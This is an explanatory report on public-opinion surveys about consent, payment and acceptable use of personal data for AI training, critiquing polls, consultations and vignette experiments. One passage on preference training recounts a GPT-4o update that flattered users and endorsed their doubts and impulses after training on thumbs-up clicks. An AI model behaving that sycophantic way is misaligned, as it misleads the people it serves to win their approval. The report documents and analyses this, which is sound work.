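# What the public thinks about consent, payment and acceptable use in AI, and what that evidence can say about whose preferences AI should follow

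## What do these surveys ask, and what do their terms mean?

Researchers who study public opinion on consent and AI ask people whether developers should get permission before training on someone's writing or photographs, whether they should pay, which uses of the finished model are acceptable, and whose values should guide it. Most of their methods come from political polling, market research and privacy studies. The answers matter in practice because governments have consulted the public on changes to copyright law, and developers collect users' judgments every day to adjust their models.

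### How posts, works and conversations become training data

Training data is the text, images, sound and conversations from which an AI model learns. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists three sources in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*: content that anyone can reach on the internet, material from partner organisations, and whatever users, hired trainers and its own researchers provide. The first source includes public blogs and discussion forums, so someone who described a divorce on an open message board years ago may have contributed training data. OpenAI states in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure under Californian law, that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

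The steps from there are much the same across developers, and the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them. The developer gathers billions of items, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), which software turns into numbers. The model is then pre-trained to predict missing words, as in OpenAI's example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are more or less random. After each guess, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that a better guess becomes more likely. Image generators learn differently. Software adds noise to a picture step by step, and the model learns to remove it.

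Training on a painting or a post therefore makes a very small change to a very large set of numbers in the model. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of what they learned from, but courts have not settled the point. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court held that one image model contained no infringing copies, and that judgment was under appeal in March 2026. Few survey respondents will know any of this, and someone who thinks a model stores family photographs in searchable form is answering a different question from someone who thinks training adjusts numbers.

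Chatbot developers already hold their users' conversations, so they don't need to collect them from elsewhere for training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some offered no way to do so.

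### How ratings shape behaviour

Pre-training alone can leave a model unhelpful or unsafe, so developers add further training stages. One stage uses preference data, which are people's rankings or ratings of model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred the second answer.

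From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, *r*. The standard formula ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

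It matters who does the rating because training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into a nearly uniform response. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B, but learns nothing about who the 40% were. If the penalty's weight is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, a chatbot that initially gave A and B equally often will, at the optimum, give A about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues count differences between raters among the method's basic statistical problems.

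Ratings can also mislead when raters agree. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably made the model more agreeable. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. A click records that an answer pleased someone at the time, which is weak evidence of how that person would want the model to behave in general.

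### Training, use and values

Three questions run through this field, and polls often blur them:

- The training question: may a developer use this material to train a model?
- The use question: may someone use the finished model for this purpose?
- The values question: whose values or preferences should the model follow?

A translator might draft her letters with ChatGPT but switch off training in the settings, accepting a use of AI while refusing training. If she then clicks thumbs-up on a good answer, the entire conversation may go into training despite her opt-out, under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. She meant to give an opinion on how the model should answer, but may also have let OpenAI train on her text. A pollster who asked her whether AI companies should be "allowed to use people's data" would get a single answer covering use, training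 and feedback, and could not tell which she had in mind.

Good questionnaires cover these matters in separate questions. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens, covered separate tasks such as identifying private individuals in images without their consent, recommending how people should vote, and giving investment advice. Those questions concern use, so they don't measure what respondents think about training.

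The values question is the hardest to put in a poll. Researchers call the values, rules or preferences that a model is trained to follow its alignment target. Some developers publish theirs in a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave. A respondent can say whether a chatbot should give legal advice without having a view on who should decide such things. The answer may also go out of date. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) assume that values change with time, culture and context, and use a mathematical model to show how an assistant tied to a person's past values could hold that person back from adapting.

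Many well-known polls ask about mood or expectations rather than consent, payment or acceptable use. In a US survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 6% expected one on personal privacy and data security. At least 51% must therefore have held mixed views, expecting a positive impact on research without expecting one on privacy. These answers don't show what people would permit.

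### Four rules on permission and payment

An opt-in rule lets a developer use data only after the person has agreed, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the person has refused. Under collective licensing, an organisation acting for many rights holders grants permission for all their works at once and shares out the fee. Payment without consent means that the owner is paid but cannot refuse the use.

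| Rule | If the owner does nothing | Can the owner refuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No use | Yes | Whatever the parties agree, possibly nothing |
| Opt-out | Use goes ahead | Yes, by objecting in time and in the right form | None, unless another rule adds it |
| Collective licensing | No use; in the "extended" form, use goes ahead | Yes, by staying out or, in the extended form, opting out | A share of the fee |
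| Payment without consent | Use goes ahead | No | An amount fixed by law or by an official body |

All four have real counterparts. The publisher HarperCollins reportedly asked its authors to opt in for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. OpenAI applies an opt-out rule to individual users of ChatGPT and an opt-in rule to business customers. Collective licensing is long established in music and publishing. According to UK government figures, the British organisations that run it represented over 600,000 rights holders and paid out more than £2.5 billion in 2024–25. British law also has a long-standing example of payment without consent. A performer on a sound recording cannot stop a station from broadcasting it, but the owner of the recording owes the performer a fair payment.

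India may apply that last rule to AI. In December 2025 a government committee rejected both free use and voluntary licensing and proposed a mandatory licence, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, but they would have to pay. Owners could not opt out, as Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* explains. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

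The difference between opt-in and opt-out depends a good deal on how hard it is to say no. When the UK government considered an opt-out rule for copyright works, it could not forecast the effect. If objecting were easy, so many owners might object that developers would need licences much as they do now. If objecting were hard, the rule would come close to allowing free use, and individual creators would be least able to protect themselves. It also matters who can opt out. OpenAI lets website owners block its crawler, the program that collects pages, but a person who only posted on the site cannot block it. A survey that asks whether people should "be able to opt out" doesn't specify how hard objecting would be or who could do it. Similarly, a respondent who agrees that creators "should be paid" might welcome the Indian scheme or be appalled by it.

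### The kinds of study

A representative poll puts the same questions to a sample chosen or weighted to match a population on stated traits, usually age, sex, region and education. Of the methods covered here, only this one is designed to estimate what share of a country holds a view. The sample may still differ from the population on other traits. For example, if people who care about privacy avoid online surveys, weighting by age will not correct for their absence.

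A convenience survey questions whoever is easy to reach, such as students, a newsletter's readers, or people who do small paid tasks on a website. Its percentages describe only the people who answered. Researchers still learn from it which reasons people give and whether a questionnaire makes sense.

In a public consultation, a government invites anyone to respond, and the people with the most at stake are the ones who do. The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Only 3% supported the opt-out rule that ministers then preferred. Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had circulated, so the 3% is not an estimate of British opinion. The responses are much better evidence of the arguments, including the complaint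 that an individual artist could hardly opt out every copy of every work. The government later dropped its preference and gave the strength of these views as one of its reasons.

Experiments are better at finding causes. In a vignette experiment, people judge short scenarios whose details the researcher varies at random. Half the participants might read that a hospital trains a model on patient records, and the other half that an advertising firm does so, with every other word the same. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average approval larger than chance would produce comes from the change of organisation. Researchers use this design to test contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. In a choice experiment (also called a conjoint experiment), people choose between options that differ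 in several features at once, such as two chatbots with different prices, data policies and levels of accuracy. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's decisions and, if price is one of the features, put a money value on the others. Both designs use imagined situations, and a finding from volunteers may not carry over to the wider public.

In a deliberative panel, a few dozen or a few hundred people, often chosen by lot, read briefing papers, meet experts and discuss the subject before giving their views. The results indicate what people might conclude if they had time to learn about the subject. But by the end the members no longer resemble the wider public, who haven't been briefed, and the organisers' choice of papers and speakers can influence the result.

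### Sampling error and what it leaves out

Polls usually come with a margin of error. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 adults at random and half of them say yes. The standard error, which measures how far such a result typically differs from the true figure by chance, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or about 0.016. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points either way, and the result falls within that distance of the true figure in 95% of such polls. The margin is larger for smaller groups, reaching nearly 10 points for 100 respondents aged under 25. When two polls of 1,000 are compared, a change of less than about 4.4 points could be chance. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, and this 14-point rise is well above that threshold.

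The margin of error calculation assumes that everyone had a known chance of selection, and it covers only random sampling error. It would give the 3% in the British consultation a margin of 0.3 points, but that margin is meaningless because the consultation doesn't meet the assumption. A survey of work and AI by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG reached 48,340 people in 47 countries, enough for a margin of under half a point on the pooled figures. Yet the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field from the Stanford University institute HAI, warns that the survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have had the same problem.

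The margin of error also doesn't cover the effects of a question's wording or the answers offered. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, while 16% chose "not sure". Excluding people who were unsure or gave no answer raises the 71% to 85%. If the survey had not offered "not sure", the result would have been different again, depending on which answers those people chose instead, but the reported margin of error could have been the same.

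## Do people think AI developers should ask before training on their data?

Most people want developers to ask first. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 that include a direct question on this all support that conclusion, but there are few of them, and campaign groups paid for two. Many more surveys measure people's general worry about personal data, which is weaker evidence of their views on training.

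### The European poll and the Digital Omnibus

In a YouGov survey of six EU countries, between 73% and 87% of respondents, depending on the country, opposed letting technology companies train AI on personal data without first getting permission, even with a chance to opt out afterwards. Between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Google and OpenAI to protect their personal data when developing AI. YouGov surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and Ireland between 11 and 18 November 2026. The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the survey and announced the results in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026).

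Few polls describe an opt-out rule and have people judge it, so this one comes closer than most to a real policy choice. Sampling error is about three points at most in each country, too small to explain majorities of this size. The wording is a bigger worry, because describing companies as acting without permission makes it easier to object, especially if respondents read nothing about what the training is for. Palstra paraphrased the question without printing it. People vs Big Tech supplies the full tables only on request, and its announcement doesn't show how many people were undecided. YouGov also surveyed 2,366 adults in the UK, but the announcement gives no UK figure on training.

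The group used the results to campaign against the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without consent if its reasons outweigh the rights of the people concerned. The proposal would add an Article 88c to make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to train, test and validate AI systems (Loyens & Loeff, *The Digital Omnibus*). In practice, this would give Europe an opt-out rule for training.

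According to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the proposal would also loosen the ban on using sensitive data, such as health status or ethnic origin, when developers need it for AI and meet certain conditions. The poll's phrase "personal data" covers both a holiday photo and a diagnosis, so respondents may have had either in mind.

The poll concerns one of two Omnibus bills, the one on data and cybersecurity. Parliament was still negotiating it in December 2026, with a committee vote due in 2027. The other bill, which amends the EU's AI rules, moved quickly, and Parliament adopted its negotiating position on it in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

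Ava Lee, director of People vs Big Tech, described this kind of training as "illegal up until now". Meta disagrees, and has already relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for doing it. Datenschutz Hamburg, the local regulator, announced in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that the company planned to train on the public data of all its adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from 27 May 2025, unless they objected.

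The privacy group noyb considers Meta's training unlawful and commissioned a Gallup Institute poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany to support that argument. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (noyb, *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025). The other 93% did not necessarily object, since some may not have cared either way. noyb argues that the legal test of legitimate interests depends partly on what users reasonably expect, but the 7% figure measures what they want. The 73% who had heard of Meta's plans may have expected the training and disliked it.

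The same poll is more useful as evidence that, under an opt-out rule, a company can train on the data of people who never learned of its plans. More than a quarter of the users had heard nothing about the plans. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered seeing the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, just 21% recalled Meta telling them.

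### The Americans who took neither side

An earlier American poll had a much less one-sided result. On 2 and 3 May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 US adults whether developers should be permitted to train AI "on the open internet", and told them that it contains a lot of copyrighted data. Overall, 44% said developers should not be allowed to, 20% said they should, and 36% took neither side. Opposition differed little by party, at 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

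Leaving out the undecided turns this into a large majority:

44 / (44 + 20) = 0.69

So 69% of the people who took a side were opposed. The figure for all adults would be the same if the undecided eventually split the same way, but nobody knows whether they would. If they split evenly, opposition would be 62% (44 + 18). If they all went one way, it would be either 44% or 80%. Anyone who quotes the 69% should say that it excludes more than a third of the sample.

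Many respondents in the same poll were also unsure whether AI companies had permission from copyright holders. While 28% thought the companies rarely or never had it, 22% thought they always or usually did, and the rest gave other answers.

Even the 69% is below the lowest European figure from 2026. But the two polls differ in date, country and wording, and there's no way to tell which difference matters most. YouGov's American question didn't mention consent, so a blogger who would let a company train on her posts if it asked had no good way to say so and might have chosen any of the answers.

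### One Australian survey, several answers

The best-designed survey on the subject is the *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). In March 2026, OAIC's contractor surveyed 1,504 adults from a panel recruited by random selection, whereas most online polls rely on volunteers. Several questions cover training and consent, and the answers vary a good deal.

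| What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Training AI models and products, such as chatbots, on personal information collected to provide a service | 93% said it was not fair and reasonable |
| Training AI on such information after the service has ended | 71% said it was unacceptable, including 45% who said very unacceptable |
| Conditions an organisation must meet before using AI for a decision that might affect them | 76% chose "my personal information is not used to train external AI systems without my consent" |
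| Situations in which collecting personal information feels acceptable (several answers possible) | 68% chose having the option to opt in or consent, 61% being able to opt out of non-essential collection, and 8% said it never does |

The gap between 93% and 71% is hard to explain on principle. Training on someone's information after the service has ended seems, if anything, harder to justify than training on it during the service, yet fewer people objected. The form of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. The 93% comes from a list of practices, most of which were rejected by at least nine in ten respondents, including selling personal information (96%) and collecting people's photos from social media without their knowledge (92%). Some respondents may have fallen into a habit of saying no, though not all did, since 30% thought it fair to target adults with advertising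 based on non-sensitive information. Still, "about seven in ten Australians object" is a safer summary than the 93%.

The Australian result in the last row of the table complicates the European one. The shares for opting in and opting out add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents chose both. These people saw an opt-out as one of the things that can make data collection acceptable, whereas most Europeans in the YouGov poll rejected training even with one. But the Australian question was about collecting data in general, and people may well be stricter about AI.

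Being asked for consent doesn't satisfy people if they feel they can't refuse. In the OAIC survey, 68% said requests for consent rarely or never feel like a real choice, and 52% said they share information because they would otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities. A developer could meet an opt-in rule with a box that users must tick to continue, but many users would not feel they had really agreed.

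In June 2026, participants in Australian focus groups made a similar complaint about employers using AI to monitor staff (Talbot Mills Research, 2026, *Consolidated findings*). They thought consent was necessary but not enough, because a worker who agrees in order to keep a job has not chosen freely. "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent," one said. A few focus groups can't show how common this view is, and monitoring at work differs from training AI on people's data, but the reasoning would apply to any service that people can't easily do without.

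### Worry about data in general

Most regulators and consumer organisations ask about data privacy in general rather than AI training. In a national survey of 2,010 Australians in January 2026, Talbot Mills Research found that 87% considered digital privacy important, the highest figure among the ten issues listed, and that 82% were concerned about data privacy breaches and surveillance. In New Zealand, 82% of respondents to the Privacy Commissioner's 2026 survey wanted more say in how their personal information is collected and used, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The result was the same in 2025, when the survey used the phrase "more control and choice" instead of "more say".

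Britain looks similar. In a May 2026 survey of 2,074 UK adults, carried out by a polling firm for the consumer organisation Which?, 71% were worried about how businesses collect and use data about them, up from 60% in August 2023. In Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, the most common reasons people gave in their own words were not knowing what businesses do with the data, the sale of data to third parties, and a lack of control. On a separate question about data security, just over half of the worried respondents mentioned hacking or scams. None of the questions was about AI training, so these totals may include people who fear having a card number stolen but have no view on how AI companies get their data.

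The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Public Attitudes Survey* (2025) addresses the question a little more directly. It covered 1,034 adults in May 2025, drawn from an online panel of volunteers. Some 74% were concerned about their data being used in ways they don't agree with or understand, compared with 61% who were concerned about AI and how it is used. Part of the objection to training may therefore be an objection to not being asked. In addition, 73% thought it important for organisations to comply with data protection rules even if that slightly delayed bringing a product to market. This is only weak evidence of whether they would accept a longer delay.

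Decision Marketing's *Brits demanding greater data transparency in AI age* reports that 61% of UK consumers in a 2026 Usercentrics poll were uncomfortable with their personal data being used to train AI models. Usercentrics sells software for managing consent, so it has a commercial interest in the result. People can also be uncomfortable with a use of their data that they would still permit.

The largest official survey found more favourable views of data use. The British science ministry, DSIT (2026), collected usable answers from 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, with about a quarter of households responding. 64% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, and 8% disagreed. A smaller majority, 54%, were comfortable with businesses using data to uncover patterns and trends. Training a model is one way of finding patterns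 in data, so the question literally covers it, but most people probably pictured something more like a supermarket studying its sales. DSIT also found that 35% trusted big technology companies to keep personal data safe, and 18% trusted social media companies to do so.

In Pew Research Center's February survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Among the half of adults who don't use chatbots, 54% said a major reason was concern about how their personal information will be used, while 45% cited distrust of the answers. None of the survey's results concerns permission to train on people's data.

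### The public and people who work on AI

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked members of the public and AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals) whether companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Of the 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Of the 76 practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

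The difference is larger than chance would produce, but the two groups' answers overlap a good deal. The test result implies that a randomly chosen practitioner will have given a more permissive answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, that figure would be 50%.

Both groups are convenience samples. Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists at one university, social media including Reddit, industry contacts, and SurveySwap, a site for finding survey respondents, and encouraged participants to share the survey. Most respondents were Europeans, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. In the public group, 77% expected AI to have a negative effect on society in the long term, compared with 40% of US adults in Pew Research Center's February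 survey. The questions and countries differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the survey attracted people who already disliked AI. Only 6% of the public group took neither side on training, compared with 36% in YouGov's American poll.

Loakman and Lin also treat the answers as views on copyrighted material, although the question asked about publicly available data. The two overlap but are not the same. A government report may be free for anyone to reuse, and a family video on YouTube raises privacy concerns whoever owns the copyright. The question also doesn't specify whether consent for a video should come from the person who uploaded it, the people in it, or the owner of the music in the background. Some of the 90% may have wanted to protect artists, and others their own posts.

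Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners were more permissive because they see licensing as slow and expensive, and because faster development could benefit their pay and careers. The study didn't test either explanation. Practitioners may also have a clearer idea of how little any single post changes a model, and the survey can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of self-interest.

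## What has to be true for people to accept a use of their data?

Most of the polls described so far asked about "personal data" or "publicly available data" without specifying who would receive it or why. Experiments that vary those details can show which ones people care about. In studies of health data, the purpose of the use matters a great deal, and so does asking permission. In the main experiment on chatbot conversations, however, only safeguards, such as telling people about the collection, made a detectable difference. There are still good reasons to doubt that chatbot users are indifferent to who gets their conversations and why.

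### Five details of an information flow

Many of these experiments start from contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004. A full description of a flow has five parameters:

- The data type is the kind of information, such as symptoms or a salary.
- The data subject is the person it is about.
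- The sender is whoever passes it on.
- The recipient is whoever gets it.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which it moves, for example with consent, in confidence or for a fee.

Suppose a man describes his chest pains to a health chatbot. The company that runs it notifies him and then sends the conversation to his cardiologist. The data type is symptoms, the man is the data subject, the company is the sender, the cardiologist is the recipient, and the transmission principle is advance notice. Now suppose the company sends the same conversation, with the same notice, to his life insurer. Only the recipient has changed, but many people who accepted the first flow would object to the second, because they expect a patient's symptoms to reach his doctors but not his insurer.

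Researchers often add purpose to the five parameters, because a single recipient can use the same data for very different things. A hospital could use the man's conversation to plan his treatment or to advertise a private clinic.

### The ChatGPT experiment

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied the theory to conversations with ChatGPT. They recruited 300 US users through an online platform that pays people to take part in research. This convenience sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and college graduates than the US population.

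Each participant read 30 vignettes about someone else receiving their ChatGPT conversations. Software filled seven gaps in a standard paragraph at random:

- the recipient (seven options, including a hospital, an insurance company and a big tech company)
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose (eight options, including training future AI models, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism)
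- the content (all conversations, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical questions)
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent in advance, merely informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details

After each vignette, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that this was an appropriate use of their data, and how far they agreed that it would concern them. This produced 9,000 ratings of each kind. The average was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern, so participants tended to disapprove of the uses described.

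The table shows how much selected changes moved the ratings, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero by the usual 5% standard.

| Change in the vignette | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −0.4* | +0.2* |
| Conversations not anonymous, instead of anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1* |
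| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big tech company, instead of a hospital | +1.3* | +0.2* |
| Personalising advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.7* | +0.1* |
| Training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.4* | +0.5* |
| Health conversations, instead of all conversations | −0.4* | +1.3* |

Location made no detectable difference either, but that result is secure only for concern. The appropriateness figures printed for location repeat two of the figures for recipients, apparently by mistake. The effect of anonymity is also less certain than Tran and colleagues suggest. They report a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if anonymity had no effect) below 0.001, but their estimate and standard error imply about 0.02.

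Even the effects that pass the test are small. The model predicts an appropriateness rating of about 41 when a hospital receives the data and all three safeguards are in place. Removing the safeguards lowers it by 7.5 points, to about 34. Both ratings are below the neutral point of 50, so the safeguards made sharing less objectionable but not acceptable to the average participant.

Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters, but their figures show more narrowly that participants objected to not being informed, and found being informed about as acceptable as being asked for consent. The vignettes also mentioned only that the user had been asked, not whether they had agreed, so a participant could reasonably imagine having refused. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people prefer an opt-in rule to simple notice.

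Participants who worried more about privacy in general rated every kind of sharing as less appropriate. Asking or informing people had about the same effect on their ratings as on everyone else's, so the effect doesn't come only from a worried minority.

The same survey asked what people would trade for a premium chatbot subscription "valued at $200 a month". On the 0 to 100 scale, average willingness to give access was 61 for chatbot history, but only 37 for search history, 27 for the user's device and 25 for email. Tran and colleagues take this to mean that $200 in value is not enough to buy access to people's wider data. But 72% of participants used the free version of ChatGPT and only 2% had its most expensive subscription, so few may have thought the premium service was worth $200 to them. They might have answered differently if offered cash.

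### Recipients and purposes in health research

Researchers have run similar experiments on health data for longer, and with larger and better samples. *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* (Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2020 survey of 3,539 US adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses. Each person rated nine scenarios about diabetes care, from 1 (definitely would not share) to 5 (definitely would share). The scenarios varied the type of data, the user, the purpose and four privacy protections.

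Purpose had the largest effect of any single feature. Compared with research, using the data to market a diabetes drug lowered willingness by 0.40 points. Asking permission raised it by 0.32. The other protections had smaller effects, with a right to have the data deleted adding 0.16, review by experts 0.13, and letting people see the data 0.08. Willingness was 0.17 lower when the data went to a technology company instead of a university hospital. The type of data mattered least. Willingness was only 0.08 higher for medical records than for location data from a phone.

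People were about as willing to share data for a technology company's marketing with all four protections as for a university hospital's research with none. Switching from the hospital's research to the company's marketing lowered willingness by 0.57 points, while the four protections together raised it by 0.69. Permission alone made up for just over half of the drop.

*US Privacy Laws Go Against Public Preferences and Impede Public Health* (Schmit, Giannouchos and colleagues, 2021) reports a February 2020 survey of 504 US adults. Respondents compared pairs of scenarios in which an organisation reused identifiable data without permission, and chose the one they were more comfortable with. Purpose again mattered most. On the study's preference scale, 21.8 points separated the most popular purpose, promoting population health, from the least popular, making a profit. Universities were 10.9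 points ahead of businesses, and the types of data differed by only 4 points. Respondents had to choose a scenario even if they hated both, so the results rank the uses but don't show that people would accept even the most popular one.

The most popular combination was university researchers using education records to promote population health, which US federal law prohibited at the time, according to Schmit and colleagues. The least popular was businesses using customer data for profit, which was legal and common.

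*Consent for use of personal information for health research* (2009) surveyed people about using the same prescribing information for different purposes. When the purpose was to improve the quality of care, the most common response was "just use it", chosen by 35–40%. When the purpose was marketing, over 40% said nobody should use the information at all.

*Not all information is equally important*, a 2026 study of consent to genetic testing for hereditary cancer, found that it mattered to participants where their data would be sent or stored. More than 80% said they would agree to 11 of the 14 items on a consent form, but only 52% would agree to the transfer of their health data to a country outside the EU, and 46% to its storage in the hospital's general information system. The 46% figure suggests that people may also care how many staff inside a trusted institution can see their results.

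Interviews help explain why recipients matter. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, spoke to seven heart patients aged 55 to 74 about sharing data from their own health tracking. The patients trusted doctors and researchers, and were happy to decide quickly about sharing with them. They were warier of insurers and public authorities, and several wanted detailed controls for recipients they trusted less. One called health data a "gold mine for insurance", and another thought "authorities" sounded "like the police". Seven volunteers can't show how common these views are, but fear of higher premiums or surveillance is a plausible reason for the preferences in the larger surveys.

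### Why the chatbot result was different

Low statistical power could explain why Tran and colleagues missed small effects, but it could not explain missing large ones. Each recipient and purpose received fewer ratings than each version of a safeguard, because the study used seven recipients and eight purposes but only two or three versions of each safeguard. The estimates for anonymity and identifying details were therefore about twice as precise as those for recipients. The study could not have detected a difference between two recipients as small as the one for anonymity.

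The health studies found much larger differences, though. On a 100-point scale, the gap that Gupta and colleagues found between a hospital and a technology company would be about 4 points in the hospital's favour. That is well outside the 95% confidence interval for the same comparison in the ChatGPT experiment, which runs from 0.8 points in the hospital's favour to 3.4 points in the company's. Marketing scored 10 points below research in the health study, and the ChatGPT experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size.

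The length of the task is a more likely cause. Participants took a median of 17.5 minutes to complete the survey, which included 30 paragraphs that differed only in their details. In a pilot with 25 people, Tran and colleagues made participants spend at least five seconds on each paragraph. This made the survey noticeably longer and less popular, so they dropped the requirement and later excluded anyone who finished in under nine minutes. The minimum could only delay people who would have moved on in less than five seconds, so some pilot participants must have been skimming.

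If participants were simply careless throughout, every effect would shrink by a similar proportion. The effect of not asking permission was about half as large as in the health study, but the effect of the recipient disappeared. Selective reading could explain the difference. The recipient, location and purpose always came in the first sentence and the safeguards in the last three, so by the tenth vignette a bored participant might have learned to skip to the end. Researchers could test this by putting the sentences in random order.

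Another part of the same survey provides the best evidence that purpose does matter to these participants. When asked directly about one use at a time, they rated their willingness to let their chatbot history improve their search results at an average of 48 out of 100, and their willingness to let it make their social media posts more popular at 27. That 21-point difference is far larger than any effect in the vignettes.

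The vignettes also left out the sender, one of the theory's five parameters. They began "Your ChatGPT conversations were shared with", without saying who shared them. Some participants may have pictured OpenAI selling the conversations, and others a leak. If people thought the conversations should never have left ChatGPT, they may not have cared much who received them. Tran and colleagues similarly suggest that people might see any sharing of chatbot data as a problem, whoever receives it. If so, the result applies to sharing with outsiders, and is little evidence of how people would judge OpenAI training its own models on their chats.

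Averages can also hide disagreement. If some people trust universities more than companies and others trust them less, the average effect of the recipient could be close to zero even though everyone cares who receives their data. Individual answers about chatbot privacy are hard to predict. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine AI models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including 200 from the ChatGPT experiment. The models were given details such as each person's experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy. The best model got 40.4% of the answers right, and a person's stated attitudes were often not the most useful information.

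The ChatGPT experiment is decent evidence that people dislike secrecy and the use of identifiable data, but poor evidence that they don't care who receives their data or what it is used for.

### When people don't insist on consent

The health studies also show that people don't always require consent to accept a use of their data. *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent* (2015) reviewed earlier work on what lay people think of research that uses their data. A minority of studies found a strong preference for consent in all cases. Overall, the review found that people favoured use without consent, but often only in particular circumstances. Their support depended on trust in the organisation and varied considerably with what they learned about the safeguards.

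Consent may matter partly because it lets people judge who will use their data and why. In a 2025 survey of 400 patients and caregivers about research with their health data, *Perceptions and Willingness of Patients and Caregivers*, those who preferred specific consent most often said they wanted to know the purpose, contents and duration of the research. Those who preferred comprehensive consent cited convenience, saving time and a belief that it would help research. If so, an opt-in request that says only "we may use your data to improve our services" asks for permission without telling people what many of them want to know.

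### What people count as consent

The evidence so far is about which uses people would accept. A separate group of experiments examines when someone who said yes has really consented. This matters for AI because many developers would say their users have already agreed by accepting the terms of service.

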